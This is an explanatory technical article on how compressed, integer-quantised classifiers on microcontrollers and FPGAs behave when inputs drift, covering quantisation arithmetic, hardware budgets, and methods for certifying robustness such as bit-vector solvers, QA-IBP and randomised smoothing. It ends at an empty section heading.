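# Robustness of compressed classifiers on constrained hardware when inputs differ from training data

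## Compression, hardware limits and what a robustness guarantee says

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as an image or a second of sound, to one of a fixed list of classes. Many classifiers are neural networks, which are made of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers (the weights), adds the products and passes the results (the activations) to the next layer. Developers usually train these networks on large computers in 32-bit floating-point format (FP32). Wearable health monitors, farm sensors and the readout electronics of particle detectors have far less memory, energy or time available, so engineers compress the network before deploying it on them.

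Compression changes the function the network computes. The change is usually small on test data that resemble the training data, and engineers routinely check it there. Inputs in the field can differ from the training data because a sensor ages, the device encounters something its designers didn't anticipate, or someone tries to fool it. The effect of compression on a classifier's answers in those cases depends partly on the details of the arithmetic.

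The main method of compression is quantisation, which represents a network's weights, and often its activations, as low-bit integers. The usual choice is the 8-bit integer (INT8), which takes one byte instead of the four needed for a 32-bit floating-point number (FP32). *Quantized Neural Networks for Microcontrollers*, a survey by Abushahla, Varam and colleagues (2025), puts the energy of an INT8 multiply-and-add at roughly a twentieth of the FP32 figure.

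### Rounding and clipping

Uniform quantisation lays evenly spaced levels over an interval of real numbers. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, define it by three parameters: a scale s, which is the distance between neighbouring levels; a zero-point z, the integer that stands for real zero; and a bit-width b. A real number x becomes the integer

q = clamp(round(x / s) + z, 0, 2^b − 1)

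where "round" takes the nearest integer and "clamp" replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 2^b − 1 with 2^b − 1. The real value that q stands for is s(q − z).

With b = 8, s = 0.02 and z = 100, the 256 levels cover the interval from −2.00 to 3.10. For x = 1.237, x / s is 61.85, which rounds to 62. Adding the zero-point gives q = 162, which represents 1.24, so the error is 0.003. Inside the interval, the error is at most half a step, or 0.01. For x = 4.5, the same calculation gives 225 + 100 = 325, which is above the top level, so the clamp returns 255. This represents 3.10, so the error is 1.4, or 140 times the largest rounding error. An x of 9 would also give 255, so later layers would receive the same value for both inputs.

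Rounding error is therefore bounded for every value inside the interval, while clipping error grows without limit as values move further outside it. Engineers can widen the interval to reduce clipping, but with a fixed number of levels, each step becomes larger. If one stray value of 31 widened the interval above to run from −2 to 31, each step would be about 6.5 times as large.

Choosing the interval is called range calibration. This is simple for weights, because their values are fixed after training. Activations depend on the input, so engineers run a sample of inputs through the network and record the activation values. Abushahla and colleagues describe several rules for setting the interval from these values. One uses the minimum and maximum, which makes it sensitive to outliers. Another uses percentiles, such as the 1st and 99th, and deliberately clips about 2% of the calibration values.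 A third picks the interval with the smallest mean squared error. A device can also recompute the interval for each new input (dynamic quantisation), but this requires extra computation at every step. Abushahla and colleagues find that static quantisation, which keeps the interval fixed, is widely adopted for its simplicity and efficiency.

A fixed interval is based on the calibration sample alone, so activations clip if a brighter scene or a louder machine pushes them outside it. The half-step bound then no longer applies, but the label may still be correct because the clipped part may not have affected the network's output.

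### An integer layer

Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, showed how to run whole layers on integers alone. TensorFlow Lite, Google's software for running networks on phones and small devices, adopted their scheme. Give the weights scale s₁ and zero-point z₁, the inputs s₂ and z₂, and the outputs s₃ and z₃. Substituting these into an ordinary weighted sum and solving for the output integer gives

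q₃ = z₃ + M · [ Σ (q₁ − z₁)(q₂ − z₂) + b ], with M = s₁s₂ / s₃

where the sum runs over the inputs and b is the layer's constant offset, or bias, stored as a 32-bit integer. Everything inside the brackets is a whole number. M is not, but it depends only on the three scales, so engineers can compute it before deployment. Jacob and colleagues found that it always fell between 0 and 1, which allows the chip to replace multiplication by M with an integer multiplication and a shift of the bits to the right. The chip accumulates the products in 32 bits to avoid overflow, rescales, rounds, and clamps the result to the range from 0 to 255.

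A version written for proofs appears in Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022), in *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*. It leaves out the zero-points and has three steps:

x′ = Σ wⱼxⱼ + b

x″ = ⌊M · x′⌋

y = σ(min(2^N − 1, x″))

Here ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, N is the number of output bits, and σ is the activation function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a unit has weights 40 and −25, inputs 162 and 90, and bias 500. The weighted sum is 6,480 − 2,250 + 500 = 4,730. With M = 1/32, this rescales to 147.8, which is rounded down to 147. With M = 1/16, it rescales to 295.6, and the output is capped at 255, the 8-bit maximum.

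Jacob and colleagues round to the nearest integer instead, which would turn 147.8 into 148. Even a difference of one unit feeds into every later layer and may move an input near the border between two classes to the other side. The rounding rule is therefore part of the definition of a quantised network, and a proof about one rule does not automatically apply to a chip that uses the other.

### Quantising after training or during it

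Post-training quantisation (PTQ) converts a finished network's numbers to lower precision without retraining, using a small sample of data to calibrate their ranges. According to Nagel and colleagues, it needs no labelled data and in most cases comes close to floating-point accuracy at 8 bits. Jacob and colleagues, however, saw significant drops in accuracy with small networks, the kind that constrained hardware can run. One cause was that weight ranges could differ by a factor of more than 100 between output channels of the same layer. A single scale for the whole layer then leaves the small-range channels with very few usable levels. Many current tools therefore give each channel its own scale.

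Quantisation-aware training (QAT) simulates the rounding while the network is learning. In each forward pass, the software rounds and clamps weights and activations as the chip would, then converts them back to floating point. It keeps a full-precision copy of every weight and applies updates to that copy.

Training computes a gradient, the rate at which the error changes as each weight changes, and moves the weights against it. Rounding breaks this because a small change in a weight often leaves the rounded value, and so the output, unchanged. With steps of 0.02, for example, 0.743 and 0.744 both round to 0.74, so the true derivative is zero. The standard remedy is the straight-through estimator, which treats rounding as the identity function when computing gradients. The version Abushahla and colleagues give sets the derivative to 1 inside the clipping range and 0 outside it. Small changes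 can then add up in the stored, unrounded copy of the weight until it rounds to the next level.

The straight-through estimator goes back to a 2012 lecture by Hinton. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013), which gave it its name, calls it clearly biased. The estimated gradient has the right sign for a single layer of neurons, but even that is not certain through several layers. Researchers have proposed many smoother substitutes. In *Custom Gradient Estimators are Straight-Through Estimators in Disguise*, Schoenbauer, Moro and colleagues (2024) proved that a large class of these substitutes trains a network in almost the same way as the simple estimator, provided the starting weights and learning rate are adjusted. With adaptive training methods such as Adam, no adjustment is needed.

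What QAT minimises is

(1/n) Σ L( f(xᵢ; Q(θ)), yᵢ )

where θ stands for the weights, Q for simulated quantisation, f for the network with its activations rounded too, and L for the loss, a penalty for wrong answers. The sum runs over the n training examples xᵢ with their labels yᵢ. It contains no term for any other input.

The terms that developers add to the objective often concern the hardware. For example, *Hybrid neural denoising for resource-efficient near- and sub-threshold radio triggering* (Dorosti, Aksoy and colleagues, 2026) describes a trigger for radio antennas that detect cosmic-ray showers, built from a small denoising network and a classifier. The researchers trained the classifier on its task loss plus a constant times the estimated number of bit operations, so that training favoured a circuit that used fewer hardware resources. They also penalised each classifier for its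 number of parameters when choosing among candidate architectures.

Abushahla and colleagues describe QAT as steering a network towards flat regions of the loss, where rounding a weight does little harm. They call the result more robust, meaning robust to rounding of the weights rather than to changes in the input. Any effect of QAT on how the network handles drifted inputs is a by-product, and only experiments can establish its size and direction. Developers who want protection against input changes have to include it in the training objective, as Lechner and colleagues do by training on bounds that cover a whole neighbourhood of each example.

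Two other compression methods, pruning and distillation, often accompany quantisation. Pruning sets some weights to zero so that the device can skip them or leave them out of the circuit. Distillation trains a small network to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. Both alter the function more freely than rounding does, because pruning removes connections and a distilled network may have a different architecture, so neither has a bound comparable to the half-step bound for rounding.

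### Chips, budgets and circuits

The smallest devices commonly used to run compressed classifiers are microcontrollers, cheap chips that combine a processor and memory. Abushahla and colleagues give typical clock speeds of 40 to 400 MHz, a power budget in milliwatts and a memory footprint that is often between 64 and 256 kB for the whole machine-learning system. The Arduino Nano 33 BLE Sense, a popular hobby and research board, has 1 MB of permanent storage and 256 kB of working memory. At the low end, the CH32V003 has 16 kB of storage and 2 kB of working memory. The industry consortium MLCommons, which runs the MLPerf Tiny benchmark for such devices, gives similar figures of 10 to 250 MHz and under 50 mW, with models that usually have fewer than a million parameters. In an earlier round of results, MLCommons reported that the typical network in the benchmark was under 100 kB.

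Some microcontrollers have a neural accelerator, a block of circuitry with many multiply-and-add units and its own memory. Millar, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared several commercial ones in *Benchmarking Ultra-Low-Power µNPUs*. All of them support INT8, and one, the MAX78000, also supports weights as small as one bit. Peak speeds from catalogues may be unreliable. Millar and colleagues list the Himax WE2 at 512 billion operations per second, but Abushahla and colleagues list it at 50 billion.

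Measurements on a running board are more informative. Fanariotis, Orphanoudakis and Fotopoulos (2025), in *Evaluating the Energy Efficiency of NPU-Accelerated Machine Learning Inference on Embedded Microcontrollers*, ran six networks on one board, with and without its accelerator, and subtracted the idle board's energy use. The larger networks benefited greatly from the accelerator. It cut the time per image for TinyYolo, an object detector with 9.7 MB of weights, from 10.6 seconds to 84 milliseconds. The smallest network, which recognizes handwritten digits, ran slower on the accelerator because the fixed time needed to start it exceeded the time saved.

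A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose logic blocks and wiring an engineer can configure after manufacture. The chip becomes a circuit for one particular network instead of running a program. hls4ml, an open-source tool first developed for particle physics at CERN, automates most of the work. The tool reads a trained network and a file of settings such as clock period, number formats and degree of parallelism (Schulte, Ramhorst and colleagues, 2025, *hls4ml*). It builds a graph of the layers, simplifies it, and writes C++ code, which the chip vendor's compiler turns into a circuit description. Each layer gets its own region of the chip, and data flow from one region to the next.

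The main control is the reuse factor R. A layer with 16 inputs and 64 outputs has 1,024 weights. With R = 1, the circuit can perform all 1,024 multiplications in one clock cycle. With R = 4, it performs 256 per cycle and, in the tool's resource-saving mode, accepts a new input every four cycles. The circuit looks up the values of curved activation functions in precomputed tables, so they take the same time for every value. The design tools can therefore report the delay in clock cycles before the chip runs.

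| Network | Hardware | Delay per input | Energy or power | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 22 kB | Microcontroller core | 3.2 ms | 0.14 mJ | Fanariotis and colleagues |
| Handwritten digits, 22 kB | Core with accelerator | 5.2 ms | 0.21 mJ | Fanariotis and colleagues |
| MobileNetV2 (images), 712 kB | Microcontroller core | 320 ms | 21 mJ | Fanariotis and colleagues |
| MobileNetV2 (images), 712 kB | Core with accelerator | 8 ms | 0.40 mJ | Fanariotis and colleagues |
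| Radio trigger, 1,328 parameters | Small FPGA (Z-7020) | 13.6 µs | 0.56 W while active | Dorosti and colleagues |
| Particle-jet classifier, 16 inputs | Large FPGA (XCVU9P) | 23 ns | not given | Schulte and colleagues |

The microcontroller rows are measurements, while the FPGA rows come from the vendors' design tools after they have laid out the circuit. Delays this short are useful at CERN, where the ATLAS and CMS experiments have about 10 microseconds to decide which particle collisions to keep, and must cut some 100 terabytes per second to about 10 gigabytes per second. Three hls4ml networks already take part in that filtering, two of them anomaly detectors. However, Schulte and colleagues report that the compiler can fail on large networks, and that their most accurate jet classifier fitted on one cheap FPGA only after a library had rewritten its multiplications as shifts and additions.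 Even then, it filled 94% of the chip's lookup tables.

Budgets like these limit how a designer can handle unusual inputs. A defence that runs five networks and takes a vote uses five times the energy or five times the circuitry, and a chip that is 94% full has no room for the extra circuitry.

### How inputs differ from training data

Distribution shift is any difference between the inputs a classifier receives in use and those it was trained on. The easiest kind to study is corruption, such as noise, blur or rain added to an ordinary input, because the correct label stays the same and an experimenter can increase the severity in steps. *Recti-Q*, a 2026 paper on robot perception, reports that networks can keep their accuracy on clean images after post-training quantization (PTQ) yet degrade sharply as the corruption grows.

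Natural shift occurs when undamaged inputs change because the device moves to a new site, the seasons change, or a different group of people starts using it. For example, Dorosti and colleagues recorded the background noise for their radio trigger on one university campus, and another site would have other sources of interference. Hardware limits add a second shift. A single small FPGA can process about 74,000 time windows per second, but the antenna produces nearly two million, so a simpler filter has to select which windows reach the network. The filtered windows will differ from the unfiltered ones, and Dorosti and colleagues note that the false-alarm rate will need checking again on them.

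An out-of-distribution (OOD) input, in the strict sense, belongs to none of the classes or conditions the classifier was trained on. Some authors use the term more loosely; *Recti-Q* applies it to corrupted road signs, which still have a correct label. The strict sense matters because a standard classifier always returns the class with the highest score. A network that sorts vehicles into cars and lorries will label a horse "car" or "lorry", however accurate it is on vehicles. The device therefore needs a way to raise an alarm or decline to answer.

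Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier err. Lechner and colleagues write that changing each pixel by a few percent can fool most modern image classifiers. Such a change may be no larger than ordinary sensor noise, but noise is random, while an attacker searches for the worst case. A network can therefore label an input correctly under nearly every random disturbance of a given size and still fail on an adversarial change of the same size.

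### Four claims that pass for guarantees

Engineers, vendors and researchers use the word "guarantee" for embedded classifiers in at least four different ways. Readers can distinguish these meanings by checking which inputs a guarantee covers and what it establishes about them.

The guarantee with the broadest scope is fixed timing and arithmetic. Once the radio trigger meets its timing requirements on the Z-7020, it processes every window of 128 samples in 13.6 microseconds, even if the window is full of interference absent from the training data. The same input bits also always give the same output bits. This guarantee covers every input in the right format, but not whether the label is correct. Timing takes more work to establish on a microcontroller, where Fanariotis and colleagues distinguish average from worst-case delay and repeat their checks at different supply voltages and temperatures.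 Fixed arithmetic also does not guarantee that the circuit agrees with the software model it came from. Dorosti and colleagues measured close agreement on 4,000 traces, with the software scoring 0.968 at separating signal from noise and the simulated circuit scoring 0.966.

A certificate is a proof that the predicted label stays the same for every input in a stated set. In the usual version the set is a small box around one input x:

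for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖∞ < ε, class(x′) = class(x)

The symbol ‖ ‖∞ denotes the largest change to any single coordinate, such as a pixel. The claim holds for every input in the box, including adversarial ones. It does not cover inputs outside the box, so a certificate for small pixel changes usually does not apply to changes caused by rain or a rotated camera. It also does not guarantee that the label was correct. A network described as robust "with respect to a dataset" has a proof for each example in that dataset, but a new input in the field has no certificate until someone runs the verifier on it. Networks proved robust in floating-point arithmetic can also become vulnerable after quantisation.

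A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it certifies every true one. If a complete verifier fails to certify a property, a counterexample exists.

A statistical bound applies to random draws rather than a fixed set of inputs. Suppose a detector, with its threshold fixed in advance, raises 100 false alarms on a million noise windows. The Clopper–Pearson method, which estimates an interval for the unknown rate from such counts, gives a 95% range of roughly 0.8 to 1.2 alarms per 10,000 windows. This holds if the windows are independent draws from the same source that the detector will face in use. If the source changes, the interval does not bound the new rate, however many windows were tested. Dorosti and colleagues use the same method for the trigger's gain over a conventional threshold. For the weakest signals in that comparison, they find a factor of 63,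 with an interval from about 36 to 115. The interval is wide because there were few events. It does not account for a limitation they state elsewhere, which is that their training and test traces draw on the same library of simulated showers and the same noise campaign.

Randomised smoothing combines the two kinds of claim. It classifies many noisy copies of an input, takes a majority vote, and uses the vote to calculate a distance within which the answer cannot change. The conclusion covers every input within that distance, but the vote share is estimated from samples, so there is a small, known probability that the conclusion is false. Lechner and colleagues therefore class a smoothing method for quantised networks as a statistical guarantee rather than a formal one.

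A benchmark score covers a finite list of inputs. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* set the pass mark at 85% for image classification on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and at 90% for keyword spotting. These thresholds allow for differences in quantisation, which is sensible for comparing the speed of chips. However, the overall score does not show whether two versions of a network make the same errors. Two versions that each score 85% would disagree on 30% of the images if they erred on different ones.

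Like a test score, an attack experiment covers only the inputs tried, so a thousand failed attacks on a network don't show that every attack would fail. Lechner and colleagues point out that the usual gradient-based attacks may miss an adversarial example that exists. A proof has to cover all the allowed variants of an input at once, because there are too many to test individually. If each pixel in a 28 by 28 greyscale image may move by one level in either direction, there are up to 3^784 variants, or about 10^374.

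## Proofs that a quantised classifier resists small input changes

A quantised network is locally robust at an input x, with radius ε, if it gives the same label to every integer input in the box of radius ε around x. A proof must cover all of these inputs, so it must account for the network's own integer arithmetic. The class scores are also integers and often tie, so a certificate needs a rule for ties. Lechner and colleagues give a tie to the class that comes first in the list.

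In an 8-bit image, the radius ε is measured in grey levels. With ε = 4, each pixel may become up to 4 levels lighter or darker on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 1.6% of the range. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network labels correctly and on which it is robust. Certified accuracy includes only those that a verifier has also proved robust, so it is lower whenever the verifier runs out of time.

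### Robustness changes with the number of bits

Suppose the original network scores an input 7.1 for class 1 and 7.4 for class 2, and class 2 stays ahead throughout the box around that input. A verifier that works with real numbers can prove that the original network's label never changes within the box. That proof does not apply to an integer network that rounds these scores down to whole numbers, because both become 7 and the tie rule picks class 1.

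The same rounding can also remove an adversarial example. If class 1 is the correct label and these two scores occur somewhere inside the box, the original network misclassifies that input, but the integer network's scores tie and it outputs class 1.

Extra bits would separate the two scores, which become 7.0 and 7.25 when rounded in steps of a quarter. But rounding happens in every layer, and errors from successive layers may cancel at one precision and add up at another. *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) shows this with a tiny network. One path through it multiplies the input by 1/2, subtracts the result from 1 and multiplies the difference by 3/2. For an input of 3/2, the exact answer is 3/8.

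| Bits after the binary point | Input × 1/2 | 1 minus that | Result × 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 |

The output is too high with one bit, too low with two and exact with three. The border between the classes was placed so that the network is robust around this input with one or three bits but not with two. Around a different input, the same network is robust with two bits but not with one or three.

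They then tested a real classifier with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, trained on the MNIST handwritten digits. They quantised it to between 6 and 10 bits without retraining and checked 300 test images, most with radius 1 and the rest with radius 2. Every method finished on 244 of them, and the accuracy figures below refer to those. The "proof lost" column gives the share of images on which the real-valued network is robust and the quantised one is not.

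| Bits | Correct | Correct and robust | Proof lost | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4% | 69.7% | 25.0% | 18 min |
| 7 | 91.8% | 86.5% | 6.6% | 1 h 29 min |
| 8 | 92.2% | 88.9% | 2.9% | 3 h 41 min |
| 9 | 94.3% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 5 h 34 min |
| 10 | 95.5% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 8 h 58 min |
| Original | 94.7% | 91.4% | | |

Most of the 25% mismatch at 6 bits is ordinary loss of accuracy. The 6-bit network mislabels 26.6% of these images without any attack, and only another 3.7% are labelled correctly but vulnerable. At 10 bits, one image out of 244 lost its robustness and one gained it. For this network, a proof that the real-valued version is robust is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that the 10-bit version is too. The 56 images on which some method timed out were probably harder than average, so the true mismatch may be somewhat larger.

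The table also shows a risk in choosing the bit-width by test accuracy. A developer who wants 90% test accuracy would stop at 7 bits, but robust accuracy passes 90% only at 9 bits. Higher bit-widths also don't make every image more robust, since some images were robust at 7 bits but vulnerable at 9 and 10.

### Bit-vector solvers

Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner obtained these results with a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that takes a logical formula and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. In a bit-vector formula, the variables are fixed-length strings of bits, and the operations are those of a processor, such as adding, multiplying, shifting and comparing.

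The verifier builds a formula requiring that the input lies in the box around x, that each unit's value follows from the previous layer by the exact integer arithmetic, including shifts, rounding and clamping, and that some class other than the original has the highest score. Any solution is an adversarial example, and if the solver proves that none exists, the network is robust at x. The method is sound and complete for the arithmetic in the formula.

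The method is slow, and its speed depends even on the order of the additions in the formula. A chip adds the products in a layer one after another. When the formula copied this order, the solver Boolector took a median of 3 hours 25 minutes at 6 bits and finished no checks within 16 hours at 7 bits and above. Giacobbe and colleagues got the times in the table above by regrouping each sum as a balanced tree, halving it repeatedly, which gives the same total. Three other solvers failed at 6 bits with either layout. At the 8-bit pace, checking all 10,000 MNIST test images one at a time would take about four years for a network with 890 units.

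Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, cut verification time by simplifying the formula before solving it. They first compute a range for each unit's value that holds for every input in the box. If a unit's range lies below the upper clamp, for instance, they delete the clamped case from the formula. They also give each variable only as many bits as its range needs, and they reuse multiplications, for example by computing 6x as 3x shifted left by one bit.

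On a 6-bit network with the same layer sizes, the median time for images the solver finished was 5 seconds, compared with 2,798 seconds using the older encoding and the same underlying solver. Most of the gain came from deleting cases. Without that step, the solver finished 88 instances instead of 318, while removing either of the other two simplifications reduced that number by only two or three.

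Fewer proofs finished as the box grew. On MNIST, the solver decided all images at radius 1, 74% at radius 3 and 56% at radius 4. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format, it decided 41% at radius 4.

### How hard the problem is in theory

Henzinger and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason for the slowness, concluding that quantisation itself makes verification harder. Verifying a real-valued network against linear conditions is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. They proved that verifying a quantised network against bit-vector conditions is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem solvable with a moderate amount of memory. Computer scientists believe that some of those problems are harder than any whose solutions can be checked quickly.

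Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, instead attribute the extra difficulty to the richer language for stating conditions. They show that verification stays NP-complete for both linear and bit-vector conditions when the precision of the arithmetic is fixed.

The construction in the hardness proof differs from practical robustness checks on microcontrollers. It packs an entire truth table into one unit, which therefore needs 2^k bits, where k is the number of variables of one kind in the formula it encodes. The problem statement stays short only because it gives the number of bits as a numeral. No microcontroller has registers that wide, and local robustness needs only comparisons between outputs, which are linear conditions.

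In theory, verifying a classifier quantised for an 8-bit chip belongs to the same complexity class as verifying a real-valued one. Quantised verification is slower because real-valued verifiers rely on linear programming, which works well when the activation function consists of two straight pieces, as the usual one does. The integer version of that function is a staircase with a flat step for each of its 256 values, which linear programming handles less well.

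### Propagating bounds through integer layers

Lechner and colleagues prove robustness without a solver. Their method, quantisation-aware interval bound propagation (QA-IBP), calculates a lower and an upper bound for every unit, layer by layer, and also trains the network so that these bounds are tight enough for such a proof.

Each input coordinate starts with the interval from x − ε to x + ε, which the method stores as a centre μ and a half-width r. For a unit with weights wⱼ and bias b, the weighted sum then has

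centre μ′ = Σ wⱼμⱼ + b

half-width r′ = Σ |wⱼ| rⱼ

The method takes the absolute value of each weight because a negative weight flips the interval without narrowing it. The unit's bounds are μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. The method multiplies them by the scaling factor M, rounds them down and clamps them to the range that the output bits can hold. These operations never reverse the order of two numbers, so the true value stays between the bounds. The resulting bounds define the intervals for the next layer.

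The proof succeeds if the lower bound on the predicted class's output is strictly greater than the upper bound on every other class's output. The method takes little more computation than running the network twice and, unlike earlier solver-based methods, can run on a graphics processor.

For training, the loss on one example of class c is

Σ max(0, Uᵢ − L_c)

where the sum runs over the other classes i, Uᵢ is the upper bound of class i and L_c is the lower bound of the correct class. If the correct class has a lower bound of 20 and a rival has an upper bound of 26, that rival adds 6 to the loss. The straight-through estimator carries the gradient past the rounding steps. Training begins with 5,000 ordinary steps and then widens the radius gradually from 0 to 4, because wide intervals at the start would make learning unstable.

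### A worked certificate

An example classifier has one layer, two classes and no bias. Class A has weights (2, −1) and class B has weights (1, 1). The layer halves each weighted sum and rounds down. For the input (10, 2), A's score is (20 − 2)/2 = 9 and B's is (10 + 2)/2 = 6, so the label is A. Each coordinate may change by at most 1, so the first can be 9, 10 or 11 and the second 1, 2 or 3.

A's weighted sum has centre 18 and half-width 2 + 1 = 3, so it is at least 15. B's has centre 12 and half-width 1 + 1 = 2, so it is at most 14. Multiplying by 1/2 gives a lower bound of 7.5 for A and an upper bound of 7.0 for B, so a real-valued verifier would certify A. Rounding down makes both bounds 7. The training loss is already zero when the bounds are equal, but the proof needs A's lower bound to be strictly greater than B's upper bound, so the integer bounds don't certify A.

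The tie comes from combining A's minimum, which occurs at (9, 3), with B's maximum, which occurs at (11, 3). No single input produces both. Splitting the box on the first coordinate puts these two inputs in separate boxes.

| First coordinate | Lowest value of A | Highest value of B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 10 or 11 | 15/2, rounds to 7 | 14/2 = 7 | Undecided |
| 9 | 15/2, rounds to 7 | 12/2 = 6 | A certified |
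| 10 or 11 | 17/2, rounds to 8 | 14/2 = 7 | A certified |

The two smaller boxes contain all nine inputs, so the label is A for every one of them.

QA-IBP's verifier keeps a list of input boxes, starting with the one that contains every allowed change to x, and computes output bounds for one box at a time. If the bounds prove that the label is the same throughout the box, it discards the box. Otherwise it runs a gradient-based attack inside the box. If the attack finds an adversarial example, the verifier stops and reports the network as vulnerable. If the attack fails, it cuts the box in two along its widest coordinate and adds both halves to the list. When the list is empty, the network is robust at x.

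The procedure must end because the box holds finitely many integer inputs. After enough cuts, a box contains a single input, and its bounds are exact. The verifier then has to apply the tie rule, since a tie that the correct class wins would fail the strict test without being an adversarial example. Quantisation makes verification easier in this respect, because over real numbers there is no smallest box and interval methods are incomplete.

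The verifier must eventually finish, but it could take too long to be useful. For a 28 by 28 image with radius 4, the box can hold up to 9^784 (about 10^748) images, so in practice the verifier needs a time limit.

### Certified accuracy on three image sets

Lechner and colleagues trained 8-bit convolutional networks with QA-IBP and allowed the verifier 20 seconds per test image. They compared their results with those in the two solver-based papers.

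| Method | MNIST, radius 0 | MNIST, radius 1 | MNIST, radius 4 | Fashion-MNIST, radius 0 | Fashion-MNIST, radius 1 | Fashion-MNIST, radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giacobbe and colleagues | 97.1% | 92% | 0% | 85.6% | 44% | 0% |
| Henzinger and colleagues | 97.1% | 99% | 53% | 85.6% | 76% | 36% |
| QA-IBP | 99.2% | 98.8% | 95.6% | 86.3% | 80.0% | 59.8% |

Radius 0 is plain accuracy. The 99% in the second row exceeds it because that figure comes from a subset of the test images.

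The rows differ in both networks and verifiers, and the networks appear to matter more. When the researchers switched off splitting and used only the bounds and the attack, 19.2% of Fashion-MNIST images remained undecided at radius 4, compared with 18.5% with splitting. So almost all of the improvement comes from training a network whose bounds are tight even without splitting. Because some images remain undecided, the true robust accuracy on Fashion-MNIST could be anywhere from 59.8% to about 78%.

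The method failed on CIFAR-10, where random guessing among the ten classes would give 10% plain accuracy. The result depended on weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. With the strongest penalty, the network had 30.0% plain accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 4. With the weakest, it had 83.1% plain accuracy but 0% certified accuracy, even at radius 1. Larger networks gave results similar to those with the weakest penalty.

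The cause was clamping. Intervals tend to widen from layer to layer, because each half-width is a sum of absolute values. Suppose an upper bound reaches 900 and is clamped to 255. If a small change in a weight lowered the 900 to 890, the result would still be 255, so the gradient is zero and gives training no way to narrow the interval. The ordinary activations stayed inside the range, so the network could still learn to classify. A floating-point network usually has no upper limit on its activations, so it avoids this problem. The researchers suggest that future methods set the integer range to suit the bounds as well as the ordinary activations.

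### Work since QA-IBP

*Compression Aware Certified Training* (Xu and Singh, 2025) presents CACTUS, a method intended to train a network that stays provably robust at several levels of compression. At each training step, CACTUS makes a set of compressed versions of the current network and averages a loss over them. One part of the loss rewards accuracy and the other rewards tight bounds.

For quantisation, CACTUS replaces rounding with the most damaging small shift of the weights it can find. Rounding moves a weight by at most half a step, so a network that tolerates all shifts of that size also tolerates rounded weights. CACTUS reports better plain and certified accuracy than earlier methods in most of the conditions tested. However, its search for the worst shift is approximate, and it leaves out the rounding of activations, which produced the tie in the worked example. Certifying the version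 that runs on the chip therefore still requires a verifier that handles the integer arithmetic.

Other researchers work on binarised networks, whose activations, and often weights, take only two values. These networks suit older, faster solvers for true-or-false formulas. In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, Yang, Tan and Soos (2025) verify such networks with proofs that a separate program can check, nine times faster than earlier methods that produced checkable proofs. They can also estimate how many inputs violate a property, which is more informative than a single counterexample, and they certify these estimates 218 times faster than the previous approach.

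Checkable proofs matter because verifiers have bugs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) ran 13 tools on shared problems in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. They counted 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth in the main track, and one from the winner, α,β-CROWN. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none. Its developers wrote it over two months with an AI coding agent. The organisers hope to eventually require every tool to produce a checkable proof.

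The competition shows how far verification of low-bit networks still lags. The only benchmark its report describes as low-bit uses three binarised traffic-sign classifiers with about 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters. It has 45 instances, with radii from 1 to 15 grey levels and a limit of 480 seconds each. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36, leaving at most nine that could be proved, and no tool proved any. On another benchmark, the same tool proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of those properties allow only a few pixels to change, which makes them easier to prove, but the contrast suggests that size is not the main obstacle to verifying the binarised networks.

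Training has also advanced further for networks without quantisation. Ladner and colleagues list a CIFAR-10 network, not described as quantised, with 57.2% plain accuracy and 35.5% certified accuracy at a radius of 8 levels out of 255. QA-IBP's best certified accuracy was 22.4%, even at half that radius. The networks and training methods differ, so quantisation may account for only part of the gap.

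### Randomised smoothing for quantised networks

Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the input, doesn't track the arithmetic inside the network at all. In the usual floating-point version, the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If the winning class gets at least a share p of the votes in the long run, the vote cannot change within a distance of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

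where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 20 grey levels and p = 0.99, R is about 46.5.

Lin and colleagues published a version for quantised networks, IntRS, in 2021. Lechner and colleagues point out that the IntRS guarantee is statistical and covers only input changes limited in L2 norm.

The L2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, so a guarantee in this norm is hard to compare with those above. In a 28 by 28 image, changing all 784 pixels by 4 levels gives a distance of 4 × √784 = 112. The example's R of 46.5 would therefore cover a change of only one whole level in every pixel at once, but it would also cover a change of 46 levels in a single pixel, which is far outside a box of radius 4.

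Smoothing can produce a guarantee for any network and any new input without a verifier, but it requires running the network many times per input. The smallest digit classifier that Fanariotis and colleagues timed takes 3.2 milliseconds per image on a microcontroller core, so a vote over 1,000 noisy copies of an image would take 3.2 seconds. The guarantee applies only to the vote, so it does not hold for a device that classifies each input once to save energy.

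### Certificates and drifted inputs

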